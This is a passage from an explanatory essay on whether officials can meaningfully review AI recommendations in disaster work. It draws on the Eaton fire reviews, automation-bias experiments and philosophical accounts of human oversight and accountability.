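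Kat Gayle belongs to Westside Watch, a neighbourhood group that had spent six years asking the city for evacuation modelling. She was "cautiously optimistic" about getting it. Although wildfire evacuation experts in Colorado had approved the software, she worried that it might undercount vehicles and misrepresent crowded event centres.

An undercount could lead an official to overestimate the time available. In the example above, if North had 1,800 cars instead of 1,200, it would take three hours to clear instead of two and have no slack, but the official would still see an hour of slack.

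Officials answered that the software was a tool, that it would not make the final call, and that they would still consider public input. Leaving the final call to a person doesn't really meet Gayle's objection, because someone working from a wrong count of cars will probably make the wrong call. Public input is more useful because residents know which venues fill up on a Saturday. Staff have time to correct the figures while they are writing a plan, but they won't during a fire.

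### Los Angeles in January 2025

The Eaton fire gives some idea of the conditions in which a commander would have to review such a list. LAist reported that the fire killed 19 people, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue in Altadena. According to a Los Angeles Times article reposted by ArcaMax, areas east of the avenue got evacuation orders just after 7 p.m. on 7 January, but most of west Altadena got no alert until about 3:30 the next morning.

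The county Fire Department hired a consultancy, Citygate Associates, to investigate the decisions made that night, and the department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) summarises the findings. High winds had grounded the aircraft, so Unified Command, the agencies' joint leadership for the fire, could not follow its spread from the air. Orders and warnings stayed ahead of the fire until 2:18 a.m. Commanders then immediately began preparing more. The orders for areas west of Lake Avenue went out at 3:25, and the main fire front crossed the avenue at about 5:13.

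Citygate found no delay by Unified Command, though a resident could reasonably ask what happened in the 67 minutes between 2:18 and 3:25. The finding that the orders came first also depends on measuring the fire by its main front, since the Times article mentions several spot fires confirmed in west Altadena earlier in the night. Castleman, Ellis and Toohey, also in the Los Angeles Times, thought McChrystal Group's separate review for the county seemed to downplay how early the fire threatened the area. A spread model that tracked only the main front would have had the same weakness and might have ranked west Altadena low.

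A spoken recommendation can leave little record, as a dispute over one phone call shows. McChrystal Group had reported that a firefighter in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders be issued for the Altadena foothills as far as La Cañada. Unified Command staff did not recall the suggestion. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the original review, adds that the call was at 11:23 p.m. and that text messages followed at 11:30 and 11:32. The texts named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders, and mentioned neither Altadena nor La Cañada.

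The Fire Department treats the texts as confirmation that the conversation concerned Sierra Madre, a neighbouring city. McChrystal Group concludes only that the texts do not confirm a discussion of Altadena, and it left its findings and recommendations unchanged. Investigators could identify the two zones 16 months later because someone had typed the zone codes. They have only people's memories of what else was said on the phone, and a suggestion is especially hard to reconstruct if the commander never answered it.

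McChrystal Group found contradictions in county policy, but not in the protocols for sending evacuation alerts, according to the county's summary of the review (Los Angeles County, 2025). *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2025) explains that county code authorises the Office of Emergency Management to issue public alerts and warnings. The office could therefore know that it was entitled to send an alert while the agencies remained unsure whose decision the alert was supposed to announce. A program that recommended zones would not have resolved that uncertainty, and might have made it easier to overlook.

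Much of the technology trouble came from ordinary problems rather than bad recommendations. First responders and commanders could not share information consistently, which the county blames on unreliable mobile coverage, inconsistent field reporting, and platforms that didn't connect with each other. The Sheriff's dispatch system was 38 years old. The county had also been switching alert systems, from CodeRED to Genasys ALERT. McChrystal Group found a clear gap in the transition, but it did not appear to cause significant problems during the fires. The county's summary does not attribute any late order to AI.

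During the Kenneth Fire, which started the same week as the Eaton and Palisades fires, Los Angeles County mistakenly sent an evacuation alert to phones across the whole county. The county's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* includes a congressional report on the Kenneth Fire alerts among the inquiries into its response. Whatever the cause, a commander who checks only which zone should leave won't catch this kind of error, so someone also has to check where the alert will go.

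Software like Prime might have helped in Altadena by showing that the western streets needed hours to empty, and that an order had to go out long before any fire front arrived. It would also have needed current information about the fire on a night when aircraft were grounded and mobile coverage was failing. Without that, it could have produced a precise evacuation sequence based on outdated information.

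The Fire Department is testing satellite images for tracking fires when aircraft can't fly. It also supports assigning a specialist to handle intelligence during difficult fires. The specialist may matter more to the quality of a sign-off than the images, because a commander running a fire has little time to question a map.

The evidence from Los Angeles is incomplete. The county or its Fire Department commissioned both the McChrystal and Citygate reviews, and McChrystal's was not meant to assign blame. The Governor's Office and the State Auditor are still reviewing the fires, and California's Attorney General is investigating the county's response.

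### Who would do the checking?

Two studies published in August 2026 look more broadly at the American market and its expected users. Both belong to the AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE) initiative, which the Markle Foundation, a US charity, leads and funds. The initiative promotes responsible adoption of AI, so its researchers had some reason to look for promising uses.

In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, identified 1,179 products sold by 717 companies. About half of the products were for responding to disasters. The researchers did not rank or evaluate individual products, so inclusion on their list does not show that a tool works. They rarely found independently verifiable assurance about a company's AI governance. They also found that most of the products stop working when the internet connection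 fails, which would have been a serious weakness in Altadena.

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), from the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital, reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. Participants identified 40 possible uses for AI and saw the most promise in predictions to support decisions. Several were already struggling to follow information from too many sources, and said they feared misreading an important sign and so failing to act or acting wrongly. One of the 40 uses was to have AI check people's actions against criteria, the reverse of the arrangement Ladris promises.

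A shortage of staff makes a ranked list appealing but also harder to check. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the US have at most one full-time employee, according to a study that Greenberg and Anderson cite. In such an office, the person who approves the recommendation may also be answering the phone and writing the public warning, with no colleague to ask for a second opinion.

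Some managers in the study feared that staff, especially less experienced ones, would miss errors in the output of large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and base decisions on those errors. Others worried that they would be unable to understand or challenge actions based on AI. The study proposes a "human-in-the-loop" principle, under which AI supports human judgement and public officials remain accountable for the decisions.

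Greenberg and Anderson give the example of an experienced planner who checks a language model's assessment of emergency plans. This sounds like a proper review, since the planner knows the subject and can reread the plan. An incident commander with a changing list of zones may also know the subject but won't have time for such a review.

Participants also named criteria for choosing an AI product. Performance came first, cost second, and the risk of error or misuse eleventh out of 14. The ranking is weak evidence, because the study had only 49 participants and didn't focus on evacuation software. The study's sample questions for buyers don't cover how a reviewer would recognise a wrong recommendation. A county that used them to choose a product like Prime could buy it without learning what its commanders would see on the screen.

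Honolulu plans a system that uses machine learning to flag flood threats from camera footage and gauge readings. Its emergency management director, Randal Collins, has promised that an official will verify all of the system's conclusions, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier*. That check could stop a false alert, but it wouldn't reveal a flood that the system never flagged.

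### The storm graphic

An official can also bring AI into a warning without buying evacuation software. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a local emergency manager published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the Alabama coast. Grist heard this second-hand from Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. A meteorologist in Alabama had noticed the error and told her.

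According to Myers, the manager wanted people in his county to focus on the risk, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". The manager himself asked for the graphic, judged it and published it. He could presumably have rejected it, but he needed a meteorologist's knowledge to see why he should. The meteorologist saw it only after it was public.

Cases like this may be hard to count. Grist reports that most agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts believe unofficial use is widespread. Greenberg and Anderson also heard that some participants or their staff used language models through personal accounts. Those who did so said they entered only public information. That protects private data but doesn't make the answers correct, and an agency that doesn't know its staff are using a chatbot can't arrange for anyone to check the output.

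Even a good rewrite can change an official's message. Grist gave an alert from a New Mexico county to a model made by EM1, a company that sells AI software to emergency managers. The original told people near the San Juan River to evacuate but didn't name the county that sent it or specify exactly who should leave. The model produced a clearer version, with blanks for the location and the evacuation area, and Jeannette Sutton, a researcher who studies disaster alerts, thought it was far better. But the new version also told people to leave for higher ground and not to walk or drive through floodwater, instructions that weren't in the county's alert.

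EM1's customers are not yet using it to automate extreme weather alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that he would let a chatbot draft his alert but would want to control when it went out. He would also need to compare the draft with his own notes. The New Mexico original listed McGee Park as open to people, pets and RVs, but the model's version left out the RVs.

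## How often do people notice that a recommendation is wrong?

An emergency manager can catch a missing line about RVs in a chatbot's draft if he compares the draft with his own notes and trusts the notes when the two differ. In experiments, people often fail to do one or the other. The share who follow a wrong recommendation ranges from under a tenth to three quarters, depending on the people, the task and how researchers count. That range is too wide to estimate how often a sheriff or a fund manager would notice an error, but the experiments suggest which conditions make errors easier to miss.

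### Why people miss errors

The simplest explanation for missed errors is that checking takes effort. To check a recommended evacuation, an official has to open the wind readings or call a crew, while the recommendation is already on her screen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls it weak automation bias when someone follows a recommendation without consulting easily accessible evidence, and associates this with negligence.

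An official may also think the machine is a better judge than she is. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. The researchers then told participants that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but explaining why it might err still increased their trust in it. An official with this kind of trust might show what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, signing the order even though she understands that a crew's report contradicts the map.

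An official may sign a wrong order because they never opened the wind readings, or because they read them and still believed the map. These cases look the same in a log of signed orders, but the remedies probably differ. Putting the readings next to the map might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Someone can also look straight at a contradictory reading and not take it in.

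People are more likely to miss a wrong recommendation when they have several tasks, because they tend to neglect the one that seems to need them least. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained over-reliance as a problem of how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on AI advice. But a lighter workload would not eliminate the problem. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in a review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as reading a heart trace. Parasuraman and Manzey also found more automation bias when a system recommended a specific action than when it only supplied analysis. By that reasoning, a ranked list of zones to evacuate is more likely to cause automation bias than a map of where the fire may go.

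The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automating most of a job leaves the operator with the parts that nobody could automate and less practice at doing them, so she needs more training than before. An official who used to estimate clearance times by hand could compare the program's figure with her own rough estimate, but a successor who has only read the figure off a screen may not notice that 1,200 cars is too few for the neighbourhood. Bainbridge was writing about industrial automation, where people work with the equipment every day. But many counties go years between large evacuations, so an official's skill may fade whether or not she has software.

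Reviewers can't detect some errors from the information they are given. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term "automation bias" only when the reviewer could have recognised the contradictory evidence with reasonable effort. In the earlier example of three fire zones, the ranking didn't show the chance that embers would reach East within an hour. An official who approved that ranking would miss the danger without showing automation bias, and training her to be more sceptical wouldn't give her the missing information.

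### Why a reliable system is harder to check

Reviewers have less reason to check a system that is usually right. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds any error. If the system is wrong one time in five, a reviewer spends 50 minutes checking for every error she finds. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, she spends nearly 17 hours. Most people would start skipping checks well before errors became that rare, and they would have little reason to stop, because a skipped check usually does no harm.

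Lyell and Coiera report in their review that participants made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

Even if reviewers miss a larger share of a better system's errors, fewer may get through in total because the system makes fewer of them. The number that get through is the number of errors multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. In an invented example, a system makes five errors in 100 recommendations and the reviewer catches four, so one gets through. After an upgrade, the system makes three errors per 100, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches only one, so two get through. After another upgrade, it makes one error, which she misses. The same number get through as at the start, but her review no longer prevents any errors.

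### The cockpit experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported on a simulated engine emergency that pilots handled with either an electronic or a paper checklist. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the study, the electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% followed the advice even though other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With the paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so some of the 75% would presumably have made it without automation. Jovchevski and colleagues don't give the number of pilots, so it is hard to know how precise these percentages are.

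The other founding experiment, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), used students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes 80 student volunteers using a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

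Each student flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a landmark. There were 100 of these events. For half the students, an automated aid announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

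The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for the 12 events where the aid failed are calculated from the averages in Skitka's report.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

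Students with the aid followed nearly two thirds of its wrong instructions, even though a reliable gauge or map was on the same screen. They also missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3% of them. Both kinds of error were common in people who had just heard a warning about them.

The aid still improved the total score, because students gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but the benefit disappears if a mistake on one of the 12 does about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event. An evacuation model may do well on routine fires and fail on the unusual one that kills people, in which case counting correct recommendations would make it look better than it is.

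The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and gave a similar estimate for its instructions. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation doesn't show that the attitude caused the errors. An official could likewise describe her software as fallible and still act as if someone else were responsible for monitoring the fire.

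A second person may not help much. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students work either alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring the instruments. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. The second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, much as a deputy might also have to answer the phones. Teaching students about these errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

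Telling people they are accountable may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that assigning them accountability did not significantly change their performance. This weakens the case for arrangements that rely on naming a responsible official. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the more experienced of these pilots made more omission errors.

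### Newer experiments with AI advice

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Lyell and colleagues (2017) in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with no advice. The students had looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

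Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first without help and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own earlier answer. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse (57% of the changes). Those 38 are 7% of all the estimates made with advice, but the 7% does not measure how often the experts missed an error, because the 560 include estimates for which the AI was right.

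Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow bad advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Findings elsewhere are mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology paper, suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Extreme time pressure could therefore affect evacuation decisions more or less than time pressure affects diagnoses.

An expert who is unsure of her answer and has seen the AI do well before may have good reason to defer to it, so the pathologists were arguably being sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that reliance should match what the system can do in the case at hand, however confident the person feels. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on too few people with irregular incomes but accepts its score for such an applicant. The example is persuasive because the officer knows about the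 flaw. An official who doesn't know where her model is weak has a much better excuse for deferring to it.

Labeling advice as coming from an AI can change what people do. In a game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants judged how likely a partner was to cooperate, and some received advice before choosing whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labeled as coming from an AI told them to cooperate. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labeled as coming from a human expert.

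The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and accountability. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, as did participants who viewed AI more favourably. Editing tools are therefore important in evacuation software. If approving a zone takes one click and redrawing it takes five minutes, some officials will probably approve a boundary they would have changed on paper.

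Language models add a further difficulty because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI checks of software security, summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an official told to "evacuate North because Canyon Road is closed" can confirm the closure with one call. If the reason given is "the combined effect of wind, slope and vegetation", she would have to redo much of the analysis to check it, and she may become more confident without having learned anything.

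### West Point cadets and the public

Officials who run evacuations have training that most experimental volunteers lack, so a study of cadets by Kahn and colleagues is especially useful. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

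Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to tell whether the advice was right.

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2% of the time, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, views of AI and experience with it. Kahn and colleagues also report raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0%. These seem to be lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

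Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the system had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference for the public. A commander who responded like the cadets would treat a newly released evacuation tool with more caution than an established one.

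Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a single course at one academy. The two surveys were three years apart, and public experience of AI grew a great deal in that time. The cadets had also scored 77% in practice, compared with the public's 52%. The analysis adjusts for that difference, but people who are good at a task may differ in other ways too.

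The design probably also made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in an emergency. Participants gave their own answer first, which is known to reduce over-reliance, whereas an incident commander may see the software's list before she has formed a view. About half the advice was wrong, far more than any agency would tolerate, so the experiment shows little about how people behave after years of using a system that is nearly always right. It also tested only commission errors, and participants whose first answer already matched the wrong advice had nothing to change, so the figures may miss some of the harm.

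### When people distrust good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject algorithmic advice that they would accept from a person. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on people who reject an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement.

Two military disasters illustrate the dangers of trusting a system too much and too little. In 2003, during the Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed its threat classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Patriot missiles hit a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as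 civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A general instruction to be sceptical might have helped the Patriot operators, but the Vincennes crew might have done better by trusting their system more.

The West Point experiment is poor evidence that algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice) is more common than automation bias (accepting bad advice). Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which is much higher than the rate they report for automation bias. But they count advice as accepted only if the participant changed an answer to match it, and the number of rounds in their analysis suggests that they included those in which the participant had agreed with the AI from the start. With 702 people playing five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 1,560 rounds with advice, and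 the analysis has 1,592. A participant who was right, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is narrow and can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

The better evidence against widespread automation bias comes from studies of experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. When studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

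The survey suggests that earlier participants may have had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly, which is plausible for people who earn more by finishing quickly. But that doesn't explain the mammogram results, because radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate at work they do for a living. Experts probably do better in their own field than the student experiments suggest, though the size of the advantage is uncertain because the survey covers so few studies.

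### How much of this applies to a disaster?

There is little direct evidence from disaster work. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, reviewed 51 studies and called for more evaluation in real deployments. They don't count the studies that gave people wrong recommendations to see whether they would notice, and their summaries clearly describe only one. A few other studies dealt with over-reliance or misleading explanations.

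Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave participants wrong AI predictions and varied the time they had to respond. Participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25, so even with more time they accepted about a third of the wrong predictions. The summary doesn't connect the experiment to disasters, but the results suggest that 15 extra seconds can matter. A commander with a long, fast-changing list of zones might not have that long for each one.

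Many of the other results in the review measure how accurate the systems are. For example, one classified disaster videos with up to 73% accuracy, and another chose types of temporary housing with 85% accuracy. A buyer would also want to know whether people using the video system notice its errors, which occur at least 27% of the time. The review describes no experiment in which emergency managers or forecasters received a wrong recommendation about an evacuation or the release of disaster funding.

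Applying the other experiments to disasters therefore takes some guesswork. They probably make detection look too easy in one respect, because Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, whereas commanders at the Eaton fire may have had nothing dependable to compare with a model. But residents and crews phone in unprompted during a real fire, so some evidence against a recommendation would reach an official even if she never looked for it. She would also have much stronger reasons to take it seriously than a student working for course credit.

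Officials also get worse feedback than the participants in most experiments. Skitka's students saw their performance after each practice flight, and Kahn's participants learned in practice whether they had identified an aircraft correctly. A fund manager with a low threshold for releasing money will often release it correctly and then see no flood. If she judges the model by those outcomes, she may start to withhold money when she should release it. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason why people stop using automation. Evacuations can be just as hard to learn from. If crews stop a fire before it reaches the evacuation zone, nobody finds out whether the model predicted its path correctly.

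Evacuation and funding decisions differ more in the time available than in the software used. Most of these experiments gave people seconds or minutes, which is closer to what a commander has than to the 14 days Red Cross reviewers can take to comment on a draft protocol. Those reviewers can compare the proposed threshold with past floods and ask a hydrologist about the river gauge. They are still at some risk of missing errors, because automation bias also occurs in people with a single task, and a probability from a complicated model may be hard to question. An error they miss will affect every forecast while the protocol is in force.

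## When does a signature fail to be a decision?

A reviewer who misses an error may have been careless, or she may have had no real chance of catching it. An official who sees only the model's map, or who signs an order after the alerts have gone out, hasn't decided anything, however conscientious she is. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has enough power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control of her own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce risk. They hold that the first three conditions are enough to make her morally responsible for the result.

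For a signature at a disaster agency to be a decision, the signer needs roughly six things: independent information, competence, time, power to change the outcome, freedom to refuse without penalty, and accountability. An agency can fail to provide any one of these and still have a signature on every order.

### How each condition fails

A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. If a second dashboard uses the same fire detections as the model, their agreement may make her more confident without giving her any new evidence. People who see a risk score first tend to notice the evidence that fits it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest holding back the system's answer until the reviewer has formed her own.

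The signer can lack competence when an agency assigns the sign-off by rank or to whoever is on call. A duty officer from another department can confirm that the form is complete, but he won't know whether a river could plausibly rise two metres overnight. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it helps a person meet the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to know what is wrong and to act on it. They still doubt that anyone could be effective without it.

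Lack of time is less clear-cut. Sterz and colleagues count even a split-second reaction as a real decision, such as hitting the stop button when a factory robot is about to injure a worker. But the person at the button can see the danger, and only one response makes sense. An evacuation official has to work out whether the recommendation contains an error. If that check takes ten minutes and she has one, her signature shows only that she was present.

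A reviewer may also have what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which only seem to give her influence. Their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. A fund manager has a pseudo-option if her screen offers "reject" but the contract obliges the fund to pay anyway. But an option can be unattractive and still be real. If she could hold back the money but would then get an angry call from the country office, she has the power to refuse, and the remaining question is how bad the consequences would be for her.

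Overriding a recommendation often takes more effort than approving it. If only an override requires a written report, some reviewers will approve recommendations they doubt because they can't yet explain why. Sterz and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, without experimental evidence. They also warn about people with conflicting jobs. A manager whose performance review depends on releasing money quickly is a poor choice to stop a hasty release. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent such conflicts of interest, but suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions.

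Answerability means that someone can ask the reviewer why she approved the recommendation and expect her own reasons. It fails if her superiors accept "the system recommended it" as a full answer, or if five people sign and each assumes that another one checked. Sterz and colleagues treat answerability as something that can help or hinder oversight, and leave it out of their definition. That seems right for predicting whether she will catch an error. But decision authority also includes answering for the result, so an official whom nobody can question lacks full authority.

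All of these conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much of each is enough, so their account doesn't set a passing standard for a county's evacuation procedure. It is more useful for finding a condition that the procedure doesn't meet at all.

### Can the real decision come months earlier?

A person can also have authority over a release without being there when it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed this idea for weapons and then extended it to other machines, such as self-driving cars. They argue that having someone "in the loop" is not enough for control, since her task might be to push a button whenever a light comes on. They also argue that control does not require a person at the moment of action. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions when he crashes, but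 we still hold him responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" sets two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the facts and the human reasons that matter in the situation. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and that others may justifiably hold her to account for those effects.

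Tracking depends partly on what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A flood trigger could have the same weakness if it relies on a gauge that reads high whenever debris collects around it. The trigger might pay out correctly for years, because debris usually comes with floods, and then pay out on a dry day because a landslide upstream sent debris to the gauge.

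Tracing bears more directly on sign-off. By this standard, the four-minute release in Cuba could have been under human control even if nobody exercised judgement that day. The officials who endorsed the framework would have needed to understand how often the threshold was likely to be wrong, and to accept that they would have to answer for it. It is doubtful that officials usually understand this, given that Wilkinson and colleagues could rarely find the reasons behind the thresholds they reviewed. Making the decision earlier gives officials more time, but this doesn't help if they still sign without understanding the threshold.

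Even when two people both act in good faith, there may be no one who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither satisfies the tracing condition. Similarly, a hydrologist might know that a model does badly on small rivers but consider the payout the fund's responsibility, while the fund manager takes full responsibility for a model that she thinks works everywhere. Having her sign the release wouldn't solve the problem, because she already feels responsible and instead needs to learn about the model's limits from the hydrologist.

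Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators share responsibility for checking beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft before take-off, and that designers should make this check reasonably easy. A county official could do it before the fire season by asking whether she can redraw a zone, what happens after she refuses a recommendation, and on what terrain the model has failed. A company that won't answer these questions makes it harder for her to have any authority later.

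This account can lead to a different verdict from that of Sterz and colleagues. They ask whether a particular person is effective, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the whole arrangement responds to human reasons and whether someone in it understands the result and accepts responsibility for it. A well-designed trigger could therefore be under meaningful human control even though the manager who confirms the payout oversees nothing. That may be a good arrangement, provided the fund doesn't describe her confirmation as a safeguard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under full human control and serve bad ends, so a fund that knowingly set its threshold to exclude a poor district would meet both of their conditions.

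### The person nearest the accident

An official can be answerable without meeting any of the other conditions. Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a human operator may take the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of a system she barely controlled.

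One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's management and design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

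Her other main case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, fits the idea less well. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly manually. One pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and less than five minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Even so, Elish writes that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. She argues that the cockpit's design and the loss of manual flying skills made a correct response less likely. That seems a good reason to share the blame more widely, but a weaker reason to say that the pilots had little control. The Three Mile Island operators have a better excuse because their instruments misled them.

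The person closest to an accident doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that those accidents came to light slowly, after investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer, and that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, heavily publicised accidents. A fatal wildfire is that kind of event, though the outside review of the Los Angeles fires blamed staffing, technology and policy more than any one commander.

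Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability. California's immunity for officials would protect a commander from most damages suits, but it wouldn't stop reporters from naming her or the county from dismissing her. She may deserve some of this if she could have caught the error. But if all she had was a map and 20 seconds, punishing her won't improve the map or give her successor more time.

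### When review protects a bad system

An agency can more easily blame the reviewer for a failure if it has promised that she would prevent it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defines precisely. He argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the protection these policies are meant to guarantee. The policies also do harm, because requiring a person to approve the output makes officials feel safe adopting doubtful algorithms they would otherwise hesitate to use.

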